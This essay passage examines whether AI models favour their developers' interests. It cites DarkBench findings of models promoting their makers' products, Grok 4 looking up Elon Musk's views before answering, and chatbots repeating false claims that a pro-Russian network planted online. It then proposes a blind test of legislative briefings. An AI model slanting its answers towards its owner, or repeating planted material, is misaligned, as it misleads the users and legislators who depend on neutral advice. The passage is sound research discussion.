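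Some evidence suggests that models favour their makers. Kran and colleagues (2025) found in *DarkBench* that some models promoted their own developer's products over rivals'. In July 2025 users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on divisive subjects, and xAI then changed the model's instructions. The Grok case shows that an owner's views can enter a model's answers and that outsiders may discover this only after the model's release, though it did not involve advice to a legislature.

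In 2025 New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, an MP who was then the UK's technology secretary. He had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI. The reply listed ten obstacles, including worries about regulation and a lack of government support. OpenAI would benefit if ministers removed those obstacles, but a neutral adviser might have given the same list, so it is hard to tell whether the reply was biased towards OpenAI's interests.

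An entity that doesn't own a model could try to influence the model's answers by publishing large amounts of material online for it to find. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network in about a third of its tests. Other researchers found a much lower rate and thought the chatbots mostly used the network's pages when little else was available on a subject. Little else may be available on the obscure clauses of a bill.

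Nobody seems to have tested whether AI models give legislators advice that favours the models' suppliers. The dispute over state AI laws would allow such a test, because Anthropic has funded one side and OpenAI's president the other. Researchers could ask both companies' models to brief a legislator on the FRONTIER Act, without naming either company. Experts who don't know which model wrote each briefing could then judge what it leaves out. Differences that matched the companies' interests would be evidence of favouritism. The comparison would miss any slant that both companies shared, such as a preference for laws that keep smaller rivals out.
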